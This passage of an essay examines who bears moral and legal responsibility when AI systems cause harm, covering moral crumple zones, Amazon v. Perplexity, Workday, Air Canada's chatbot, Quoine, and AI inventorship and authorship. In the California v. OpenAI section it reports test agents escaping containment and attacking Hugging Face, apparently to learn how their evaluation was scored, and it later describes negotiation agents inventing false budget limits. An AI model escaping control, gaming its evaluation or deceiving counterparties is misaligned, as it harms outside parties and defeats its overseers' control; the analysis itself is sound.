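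Each company might have done nearly enough, and then none would seem to deserve much blame for a serious injury. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Königs treats it separately from the responsibility gap because it also arises without autonomous machines. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that debate about AI has focused more on who caused a harm and who must answer for it than on who has a continuing duty of care. In this example, a duty to pass on information about training data would have been more useful before the accident than arguing about percentages of blame afterwards.

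The companies could also agree in advance that the third will compensate customers and recover some of the cost from the others. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a similar arrangement for military robots called "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by saying so. Such a promise can settle who must pay and explain, but it is hard to see how it could make a careful person deserve blame.

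### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer classed the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four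 minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. News reports focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

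People in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. The pilots did stall the plane, and police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Elish argues that these mistakes draw attention away from the people who designed the system and gave someone a job that humans do badly, such as taking over suddenly after hours of watching a machine.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators also had no way of knowing the machine was failing except from patients' reports of pain.

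An engineer who approves AI-written code is more like the pilots. Suppose she has only 4.5 seconds for each line, as in the earlier example, and a faulty change gets through. The records show that she approved it, and the company can truthfully say that a person approved every change, although nobody could have read them all properly. If she relied on an AI reviewer's verdict, she is also like a pilot in Sparrow's paper, who relies on an AI system's judgement of which aircraft are hostile when deciding whether to fire.

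How much blame she deserves depends on whether she could have found the fault in the time she had, and whether she could have slowed the work down without being penalised. If she couldn't do either, most of the blame belongs to the managers who set the pace. She is still responsible if she claimed to have read code she only skimmed.

An article on AIhub extends Elish's idea to the time before an accident, when people in this position quietly correct many of the system's errors and the AI gets the credit for being reliable. An engineer who catches ten of an agent's bugs a week may lead her managers to believe the agent is safe, and they may then give her more of its code to approve.

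The team behind Claude Code avoids part of this problem by openly letting an automated reviewer handle the outer layers of the product, so no engineer's approval misleadingly suggests that a person has read those changes. If one of the changes causes harm, the team has to defend its decision to stop reading them.

### Which arguments depend on AI being a tool

Some common arguments about responsibility fail if an AI system isn't acting as a tool. One is DZone's argument that AI only follows people's rules, so its mistakes must be theirs. Another is a developer's claim that the user alone is to blame, like someone who misuses a hammer. The comparison fails if the user asked for something harmless and the agent chose the harmful step.

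Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments hold only if the AI system wasn't acting as a tool when it caused the harm. If people specified the act and could predict it, there is no responsibility gap. Both arguments also require that nobody made a blameworthy choice earlier, such as releasing the system without testing it. Evidence that AI agents act in ways nobody specified therefore isn't enough to show that nobody is responsible. List's case for blaming an AI system also applies only to something more than a tool, because the system must be able to make moral judgements and act on them.

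The arguments for holding companies responsible mostly apply whether an AI system is a tool or an agent. People can be careless in delegating a job to either, and a company that profits from a risk can owe compensation in both cases. In the invented example, model A may well have been a tool when it wrote the filter, since a person specified the task, chose its purpose and could have checked the result. Model C is harder to classify, but the company owes the injured customer compensation and an explanation either way.

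## How courts decide whose act an AI system's act is

Most legal rules apply only to what a person has done. Companies count as persons in law, but AI systems don't. So when an AI system gives a customer false or harmful advice, rejects a job applicant or enters someone's computer, a court usually has to decide which individual or company did it. Courts do this in four main ways.

| Route | What the court asks | Who usually answers for the harm |
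|---|---|---|
| The system is the user's instrument | Did the user set it to work? | The user |
| The system is the instrument of the company that built or runs it | Did the company control it, or publish its output? | That company |
| The system is a product | Was its design defective, or were the warnings inadequate? | The maker, and sometimes the seller |
| The company behind the system is a legal agent | Did another firm delegate a job to this company, which did it with software? | The company, and often the firm that delegated the job |

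A court can treat the same AI system differently depending on the complaint. It might treat an AI browser as the user's instrument when a website complains of a break-in, and as a defective product when the user complains that it leaked her password.

Product liability claims often avoid the question of who acted, because they concern how the company designed the system. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such a claim against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used for months before he died by suicide. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The two sides agreed to settle in early 2026, so no appeals court ruled on that distinction in their case.

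### Why software is not a legal agent

American judges often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under the Restatement, agency requires two persons, an agent and a principal, who both consent to the agent acting for the principal under the principal's control. For example, if a collector sends a dealer to bid at an auction, the dealer owes the collector loyalty, and the collector has to pay for whatever the dealer buys within the agreed limits.

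Software doesn't fit this definition because it isn't a person and can't give legal consent. The Restatement's commentary describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) uses this phrase to argue that only the company behind an AI agent can hold legal authority or exceed it. The commentary adds that even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same legal position as someone whose other equipment has malfunctioned.

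So a court can treat an AI system as an instrument even when it fails several of the four conditions for a tool. A judge who calls it an instrument is deciding that it has no legal status of its own, and may have no view on whether anyone could predict or check what it did.

Whether the law treats an AI system as an agent or an instrument also affects who pays for the harm it causes. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, but not for what they do on a "frolic" of their own, as an English court put it in 1834. If AI systems were legal agents, companies would be liable without fault for more of what the systems do. But a company could argue that a system asked for medical statistics was on a frolic when it broke into a website. If the law treats the system as an instrument, the company loses that excuse, though in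 many cases the victim would have to prove that the company itself was careless.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, an American appeals court called an AI agent a tool in a dispute about online shopping. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A user might ask the Assistant to find the cheapest cat food on Amazon and buy a bag. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then sends requests to Amazon.

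The law firm Ropes & Gray recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short label, the user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* of 31 October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and told it to stop. Amazon sued in November. According to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (2026), Perplexity argued that Amazon was really worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements, which Amazon disputed.

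Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It also relied on a similar Californian law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order lasting until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Search Engine Journal reported. She barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy data it had collected there.

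Chesney followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures ran a service that used Facebook with its users' consent, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power Ventures needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'.

The Ninth Circuit soon put Chesney's order on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. At the June hearing, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper, and argued that the Assistant's acts were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it, according to the law firm Bristows. Judge Eric Tung suggested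 that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", and Perplexity then goes in. He also remarked that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a news report on Stockopedia.

The panel set aside the injunction on 4 August, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Its reasoning had four main steps:

1. The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word refers to persons.
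2. However advanced the Assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
3. Accessing a computer means entering it, and on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves count as entering Amazon's servers. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed this as legally and technically correct.

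The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for asking an agent to shop.

The claim under California law failed for the same reason, although that law also covers a person who *causes* access. The panel explained that the focus is still on the person accessing or causing the access (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This step is less convincing, because a company whose servers work out how to navigate a site might well be one cause of a visit, even if the visit goes through someone else's computer.

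The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and it wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort, the part of civil law that covers harms such as negligence. It also left open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. Amazon could still regulate its own users through its terms of service.

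### Whose tool was it?

When the panel decided that the Assistant was a tool, it ruled out only the Assistant as the one who accessed Amazon. The user and Perplexity both remained possible, because the statutory definition of "whoever" that the panel cited includes companies as well as individuals. Chesney could have agreed that the Assistant was a tool and still ruled against Perplexity for using it. The panel chose the user because it was the user's computer that contacted Amazon.

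Suppose the same customer asks for the same cat food, but the browser runs in Perplexity's data centre. The request, the clicks, the purchase and the agent's performance on the four conditions are all unchanged. But Perplexity's computer now contacts Amazon, so Perplexity can no longer rely on that part of the panel's reasoning. Wu points out that agents are increasingly moving to their providers' computers. ChatGPT's agent, for instance, works on its own virtual computer.

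Wu would instead ask whose task the agent was doing. If the agent was following a user's directions, courts would presume that the agent's company shares the user's permission to enter. The presumption would end if the company used the visit for its own purposes, for example by copying Amazon's prices into a database while buying the cat food.

This test fits ordinary ideas about delegation better than one based on a computer's location. It works less well when an agent does something nobody wanted. In the Medicare example, the user wanted only statistics and the developer gained nothing from the break-in, so it is hard to say on whose behalf the agent broke in. Wu's presumption covers acts within the user's task, which leaves out many of the most worrying acts by AI agents.

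Older cases also show that the location of the machine needn't determine whose act it is. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's article, recalls a case about Cablevision, which recorded television programmes for customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets, even though, as Goldman reads the facts, the brokers operated it. Goldman thinks that a company may become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users, but that nobody yet knows how much is enough.

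Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The panel tied its ruling closely to the evidence about those servers, so the accusation could matter a lot if Amazon proves it.

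Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and told customers that letting an unauthorised agent into the store breaks the conditions they agreed to. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Under contract law, treating the agent as the user's tool may hurt the user, who is bound by those conditions. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had closed a customer's account for using the Assistant.

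### When the vendor is the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer. But federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that part of the claim to continue. She reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Workday's use of software made no difference, she wrote, because treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination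 laws in the modern era".

The alleged agent here is Workday, a company that can sign contracts, give consent and pay damages, so Lin did not need to decide whether the software was an agent. What the software did still mattered, because a vendor is much less likely to be an agent if it only sells a spreadsheet that employers set up to sort applicants by their own rules. The more of the selection Workday's software did, the stronger the case against Workday became. In the Perplexity case, the Assistant's abilities did not affect whether it was a tool.

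In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. The order was not a finding that the software had discriminated against anyone.

### Chatbots and the companies that publish their answers

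A company has a weaker argument for blaming the user when its own website gives a false answer. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to another page of the website, which explained that customers could not claim after travelling. Air Canada refused his claim.

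Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. In February 2024 he decided that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He awarded the customer, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

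The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also simpler than a dispute about an AI agent might be, because Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its site and knew what customers would ask. But the decision illustrates why a company gains little by exaggerating its chatbot's independence. Even if the chatbot had been an employee, Air Canada would normally have been liable for its careless advice.

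In September 2025, Germany's Hamburg Regional Court temporarily barred xAI from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted the claim from its account on the social network X. The court held xAI responsible because the company had adopted the claim as its own by publishing it there.

That month, the Frankfurt Regional Court considered a doctors' association's objection to an AI summary about a type of surgery, which Google had displayed with its search results. The association lost because the court did not consider the summary false when read as a whole. But the judges accepted that a false summary could in principle be an abuse of Google's power in the search market. A search company that lists links can point out that other people wrote the pages. This defence is weaker for a summary, because the company's own system produces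 the wording.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Some legal rules depend on what a person knew, and these are hard to apply when two programs make a contract and no person is watching. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, an oversight after a password change cut its own trading program off from outside prices, and the program stopped placing new orders. There were then too few orders for a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, to calculate a price. It used a fallback price that one of the firm's directors had set in advance, ten bitcoins for one ether, which was about 250 times the market price. Quoine's platform automatically bought ether at this price for customers who had been trading with borrowed money. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, which were worth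 roughly 12 bitcoins at the market price.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the law of mistake, a contract can be void if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it. B2C2's program had no knowledge in the relevant sense, and the director who wrote it learned of the trades only afterwards. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same circumstances, so the knowledge that counted was the programmer's. It therefore asked whether the director, when he wrote the program or at any time before the trades, knew that someone would accept that price only by mistake and meant to take advantage of it. The majority found that he didn't, so Quoine had broken its contracts.

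Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits a program whose author chose the number ten, but it is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. If someone tells the agent only to get a good price, and it asks for 250 times the market rate, no programmer considered that price or the circumstances in which the agent would ask for it. A court that looks for knowledge in the minds of the people who built the agent will usually find none, so the company could keep profits that an honest human trader would have to return. Mance's approach avoids this because the court considers how the trade would look to a reasonable person, which doesn't depend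 on how the program works.

### California v. OpenAI

These cases all concern systems that a company used in its business or released to customers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is closer to the development of new models. It concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI was testing agents that ran on experimental models. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's allegations.

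According to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the agents were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's research environment but reached the public internet. Hundreds of them took part in a coordinated attack that lasted about two and a half days. METR, which investigated in August, put the number at about 700 and found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, an aim nobody had given them. The state alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

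The state calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint also says the models "do not behave predictably". These two claims are compatible, as they were for the maker of Matthias's lift. OpenAI might have been unable to predict which system its agents would enter and still have had good reason to expect that some would try to get out.

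The state alleges that OpenAI itself did wrong by removing safeguards during testing, monitoring poorly and misleading the public about both. For that reason, the state's case doesn't depend on whether the agents were tools, and OpenAI would gain little by showing that they chose the attack themselves. The agents clearly failed the first condition, since nobody gave them the task of attacking Hugging Face, but a Californian law, AB 316, bars the defence that they acted on their own.

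The state sued under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A claim under the federal hacking law would raise a different problem, because that law requires *intentional* access. If the agents were tools, as the Ninth Circuit held the Assistant was, OpenAI would be the obvious candidate for their user, since no outside customer was using them. But identifying the user wouldn't establish intent, and the state says OpenAI lost control of its agents, not that anyone there meant them to break in.

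OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". Pachocki's explanation is that training for good behaviour is brittle in unfamiliar situations. This supports the view that nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, but it might also help the state's case if the company knew of this weakness before it began the tests.

The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents attacked databases of software code, a foreign government's health records and OpenAI's own infrastructure. If the state proves that the earlier incidents were similar, OpenAI will find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the later ones. However, what OpenAI knew before July matters most for the attack on Hugging Face, and incidents discovered afterwards aren't evidence of that knowledge.

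### Intent without personhood

Both *Quoine* and the Hugging Face attack raise the question of what to do when a law requires knowledge or intent and no person had it. Gervais and Nay propose that courts attribute intent to what an AI system does without making the system a legal person.

Their negotiation experiment, in which agents invented budget limits to get a better deal, shows why this might be useful. Suppose a company sends such an agent to buy a used van for up to $20,000. The agent tells the seller that it can't go above $15,000, and she accepts. If she sues for fraud, she normally has to show that someone knowingly made the false statement and meant her to rely on it. No employee did, but the agent had the true limit in its instructions and got a lower price by stating a lower limit. A court that attributed intent on this evidence could hold the company to the same standard as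 if an employee had bluffed, without pretending that the agent can own property or appear as a defendant.

In a 2024 article that Wu cites, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take nearly the opposite view. They argue that AI programs lack intentions, so the law should hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of conduct. Under this approach, the van seller would ask whether a careful company would have tested its agent for bluffing. If the company had tested it thoroughly and found nothing, she would probably lose, but she might win under Gervais and Nay's approach.

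The objective approach is easier to apply, because judges often decide what a careful company would have done and wouldn't have to infer a state of mind from a model's behaviour. Attributing intent is more useful where the law doesn't allow a claim for carelessness alone, but it seems better suited to compensation than to criminal punishment. If a careful company's AI agent obtains $5,000 by a false statement, making the company return the money is reasonable, but convicting it of fraud is harder to defend when nobody there was dishonest or reckless.

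Courts might also borrow parts of agency law without treating the software as an agent. Some of the questions courts ask in agency cases are useful here, such as what the principal asked for and whose purposes an act served. But many of agency law's answers assume that the agent is a person. For example, an agent's authority depends partly on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted, and it isn't clear how a court would establish what a language model believed, let alone whether the belief was reasonable. Agency law also controls agents by making them pay if they betray the principal, which doesn't work on software that has no money.

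It is also unclear who the principal would be. A shopping agent follows its developer's training, the instructions of the company that runs it and the customer's request. These can conflict, for instance if the company tells the agent to favour shops that pay commission and the customer asks for the cheapest cat food. A human agent who served both would normally have to tell the customer about the conflict and get her consent. Courts could place that duty on the company, which can disclose the commission and can be sued if it doesn't.

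## Who counts as inventor or author when AI did the work

Another legal question is who gets the credit, and the rights that come with it, when an AI system produces something valuable, such as a better way to train models. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has adopted the tool framing more openly than any court. In *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), it tells patent examiners that AI systems are "instruments used by human inventors", comparable to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It says AI systems may generate ideas but are still tools of the human who conceived the invention, which leaves open what happens when no human conceived it.

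### The test of conception

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. An American patent application must name the inventor, and courts identify the inventor by asking who conceived the invention. Conception means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan", and clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research or experimentation.

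For example, a person who wants a corkscrew that works with one hand has only a goal until they can describe the lever, the gear and how they fit together. They have then conceived the corkscrew, even if someone else builds it.

USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) had used a different test, which courts developed for joint inventors. Each inventor must contribute significantly to the invention, make a contribution that isn't insignificant when measured against the whole, and do more than explain what is already known. The guidance applied this test even to one person working alone with an AI system and described how various contributions would count.

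| What the person did | Enough to be an inventor? |
|---|---|
| Gave the AI system a problem | Not by itself |
| Worded the prompt to draw out a particular solution | Possibly |
| Recognised that the output was a useful invention | Not necessarily |
| Made a significant contribution to the output | Possibly |
| Designed or trained the AI system to solve that specific problem | Possibly |
| Owned or supervised the AI system | Not by itself |

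The USPTO withdrew all of this in November 2025. It reasoned that an AI system can't be a joint inventor because it isn't a person, so the test for joint inventors doesn't apply when only one human is involved. Examiners now ask only whether that human conceived the invention. The test still applies between two or more people, whether or not they used AI.

### Thaler's patent applications

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the rule around the world by applying for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that ordinarily means a human being. The court said it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

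The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. The judges held unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person and that "DABUS is not a person at all" (Insurance Journal, 2023). They did not consider whether the law should allow patents on advances that machines make autonomously. Thaler had earlier persuaded one Court of Appeal judge, Colin Birss. According to Managing IP's *AI can’t invent, UK Supreme Court rules*, Birss thought Thaler had met the legal requirement by naming what he believed to be the inventor.

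Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese organisation concerned with software law. The dismissal made final a ruling by the Intellectual Property High Court (2025) that only inventions by natural persons qualify for patents. The High Court left the treatment of AI inventions to the legislature.

None of these courts found that DABUS was incapable of inventing. The USPTO acknowledged in 2024 that an AI system "may perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship", and that the *Thaler* decisions reflected the wording of the statute rather than any limit on AI. Making DABUS a legal person wouldn't solve Thaler's problem, because companies are legal persons and American courts still don't allow them to be inventors. A company gets its patents from the employees who made the inventions.

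### When an agent finds the method

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make reinforcement learning more stable. The agent runs 300 experiments and reports that training goes better if the software halves the learning rate whenever the variation in the grader's scores falls below a certain level. In Anthropic's similar experiment on supervising strong models, people chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and the agents did the rest.

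A patent on this method would have to cover specific steps, such as measuring the variation, comparing it with a set level and halving the learning rate. The researcher had only a general goal when the work began, which isn't conception. If a human colleague had done what the agent did, the colleague would be the inventor. The agent can't be an inventor, so the method seems to have none.

Under the 2024 guidance, examiners were to reject any claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers) to which no person had contributed significantly, and the applicant couldn't fix the problem by naming someone else. The 2025 guidance doesn't describe the outcome in this case, but it should be the same. Each inventor has to swear that they believe they are an original inventor of something the patent claims, and nobody here could honestly swear that.

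The researcher might reply that she conceived the method when she read the agent's report. The 2025 guidance gives her some support, because its test is whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every required element, and by then she did. She could also take the comparison with laboratory equipment literally. A chemist who notices an unexpected compound in a flask may be its inventor, and the equipment gets no credit.

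But the agent's report contained the complete solution and explained why it worked, so she was more like someone reading a colleague's notes. The 2024 guidance cited a court decision holding that learning of and appreciating another's invention isn't conception. It is unclear whether that decision applies when the "other" is officially an instrument. If it doesn't, anyone who reads an agent's report carefully could become an inventor, and the requirement of conception would mean very little.

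Her case is much better if she suggested using the variation in scores to control the learning rate and the agent only found the best level, because she would then have supplied most of the idea. Even so, the idea might have been incomplete if finding a level that worked took extensive experimentation. Under patent law, conception in unpredictable fields, such as some areas of chemistry, may happen only when an experiment succeeds. AI training is often unpredictable too. An agent can now run hundreds of experiments with little effort, and it's unclear from the guidance whether that still counts as extensive.

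Calling the agent an instrument therefore rules it out as the inventor, but it doesn't make the researcher the inventor, just as owning a microscope doesn't make someone a discoverer. Her employer can't patent a method that no employee conceived, even though it may have to pay for a break-in that none of them planned.

The company could instead keep the method as a trade secret, which doesn't need an inventor. But this wouldn't protect it from a rival whose agent found the same method independently. Secrecy would also deprive other researchers of the published description that a patent requires. That loss might be small, since AI developers already keep many training methods secret.

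### Prompts and authorship

Thaler also tried to register a copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing an AI system called the Creativity Machine as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a human being must be the author "in the first instance". It pointed out that copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that an author's widow or children can inherit some of the rights. The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in a later case.

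In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Jason Allen does claim to be the author. He entered at least 624 text prompts into Midjourney, an image generator, before he got a picture he liked. He edited it in Photoshop, enlarged it and won a state art competition with it. The Copyright Office offered to register his edits if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He refused and sued.

Allen, who made a picture with Midjourney, argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares him to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. A photographer can pose the subject and arrange the light. But the same Midjourney prompt can produce pictures with different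 subjects, compositions and colours, so the government argues that the person who wrote the prompt didn't decide those things. Allen wouldn't disclose his prompts and said that doing so would be like explaining a magic trick.

The case was still awaiting a ruling on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Even a clear win for the government might not settle what happens with newer systems, because its brief excludes image models from 2025 onwards that let people revise a picture step by step in plain English. Those models give users more control than Allen had.

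The two offices use the word "tool" differently. The USPTO treats every AI system as a tool, however much of the inventing it does. The Copyright Office says people can own what they make with AI *to the extent* that they use it as a tool, and it denies that Allen used Midjourney that way. Its test is how much the person controlled the words, images or code in the result. This is close to the first condition for a tool, that people specify the task, but much stricter, because an engineer can specify a task well and still leave every line of the code to an agent.

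### Code that a model wrote and a person approved

An engineer might ask a coding agent to make training runs restart faster, then read and approve its changes. The Copyright Office holds that prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author, and its brief adds that "approving the result is not enough". The brief cites an older case about a woman who told a team of programmers what their software should do and how it should sort data. She wrote none of the code, and the court held that she wasn't an author. The engineer is in much the same position, except that the agent that wrote her code can't be the author either.

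She may still own part of the program. Any lines she wrote or substantially rewrote can be hers, or her employer's if she wrote them as part of her job. Someone who arranges AI-generated material creatively can own the arrangement, as the U.S. Copyright Office decided for a comic book with Midjourney images. Copyright can also cover human work still perceptible in the output, according to *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). This might help Anthropic claim copyright in Bun, the program Claude rewrote in another language, if the new version keeps enough of the structure people gave the old one.

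The courts haven't decided how this applies to code written by agents. In an article reprinted by McKool Smith, the lawyer Susan Goldsmith says the "jury is out" on whether directing an AI system to write code can count as authorship. If it can't, a company with mostly AI-written code could own the copyright in only a small part of it. Asay argues in *Artificial Code* that much of this software falls into the public domain, which also weakens open-source licences. These licences let people use code on conditions, such as sharing their improvements, and usually rely on copyright to enforce those conditions.

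Anthropic has already run into the problem of who counts as the author of AI-written code. On 31 March 2026, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines, and people copied it to sites such as GitHub. The leak led to 8,100 copyright takedown notices (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). But Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written that Claude produced "pretty much 100%" of his team's code, and another executive had made a similar claim.

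Edward Lee, who runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, points out that these statements don't establish that Claude wrote all 512,000 lines. Lee disagrees with the Copyright Office's view of prompts, but in *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs* (2026), he calls it "a really bad idea" for companies to make such boasts before the courts decide.

### One standard, and a reason to exaggerate

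The USPTO defends its rule by saying that the same standard applies to every invention, whether or not the inventor used AI. This is practical because examiners would find it very hard to measure an AI agent's share of an idea, and a chemist who used modelling software has never had to work out the software's share. Courts can concentrate on what a person knew and when, which they have long experience of judging. The USPTO also argued in 2024 that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity, and that patents on inventions without it could hinder later human inventors. Paying for research has never made anyone an inventor, though a company that pays for a thousand experiments may want a reward too.

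The main objection is that the rule rewards people for exaggerating what they did. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so a researcher who says she had the key idea will probably get her patent, while one who admits the idea came from the agent may get nothing. A human colleague whose name is left off can complain and ask a court to add it, which ordinarily provides some protection against exaggeration. An agent has no such right, and its developer may have no reason to object.

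A false account is still risky. If the company sues a competitor for using the method, the competitor can ask for the agent's records and argue that the patent is invalid because the named inventor conceived nothing. Those records may show exactly when each idea first appeared, which most human inventors' notebooks don't. But this check works only if the patent ends up in court and the company has kept the records.

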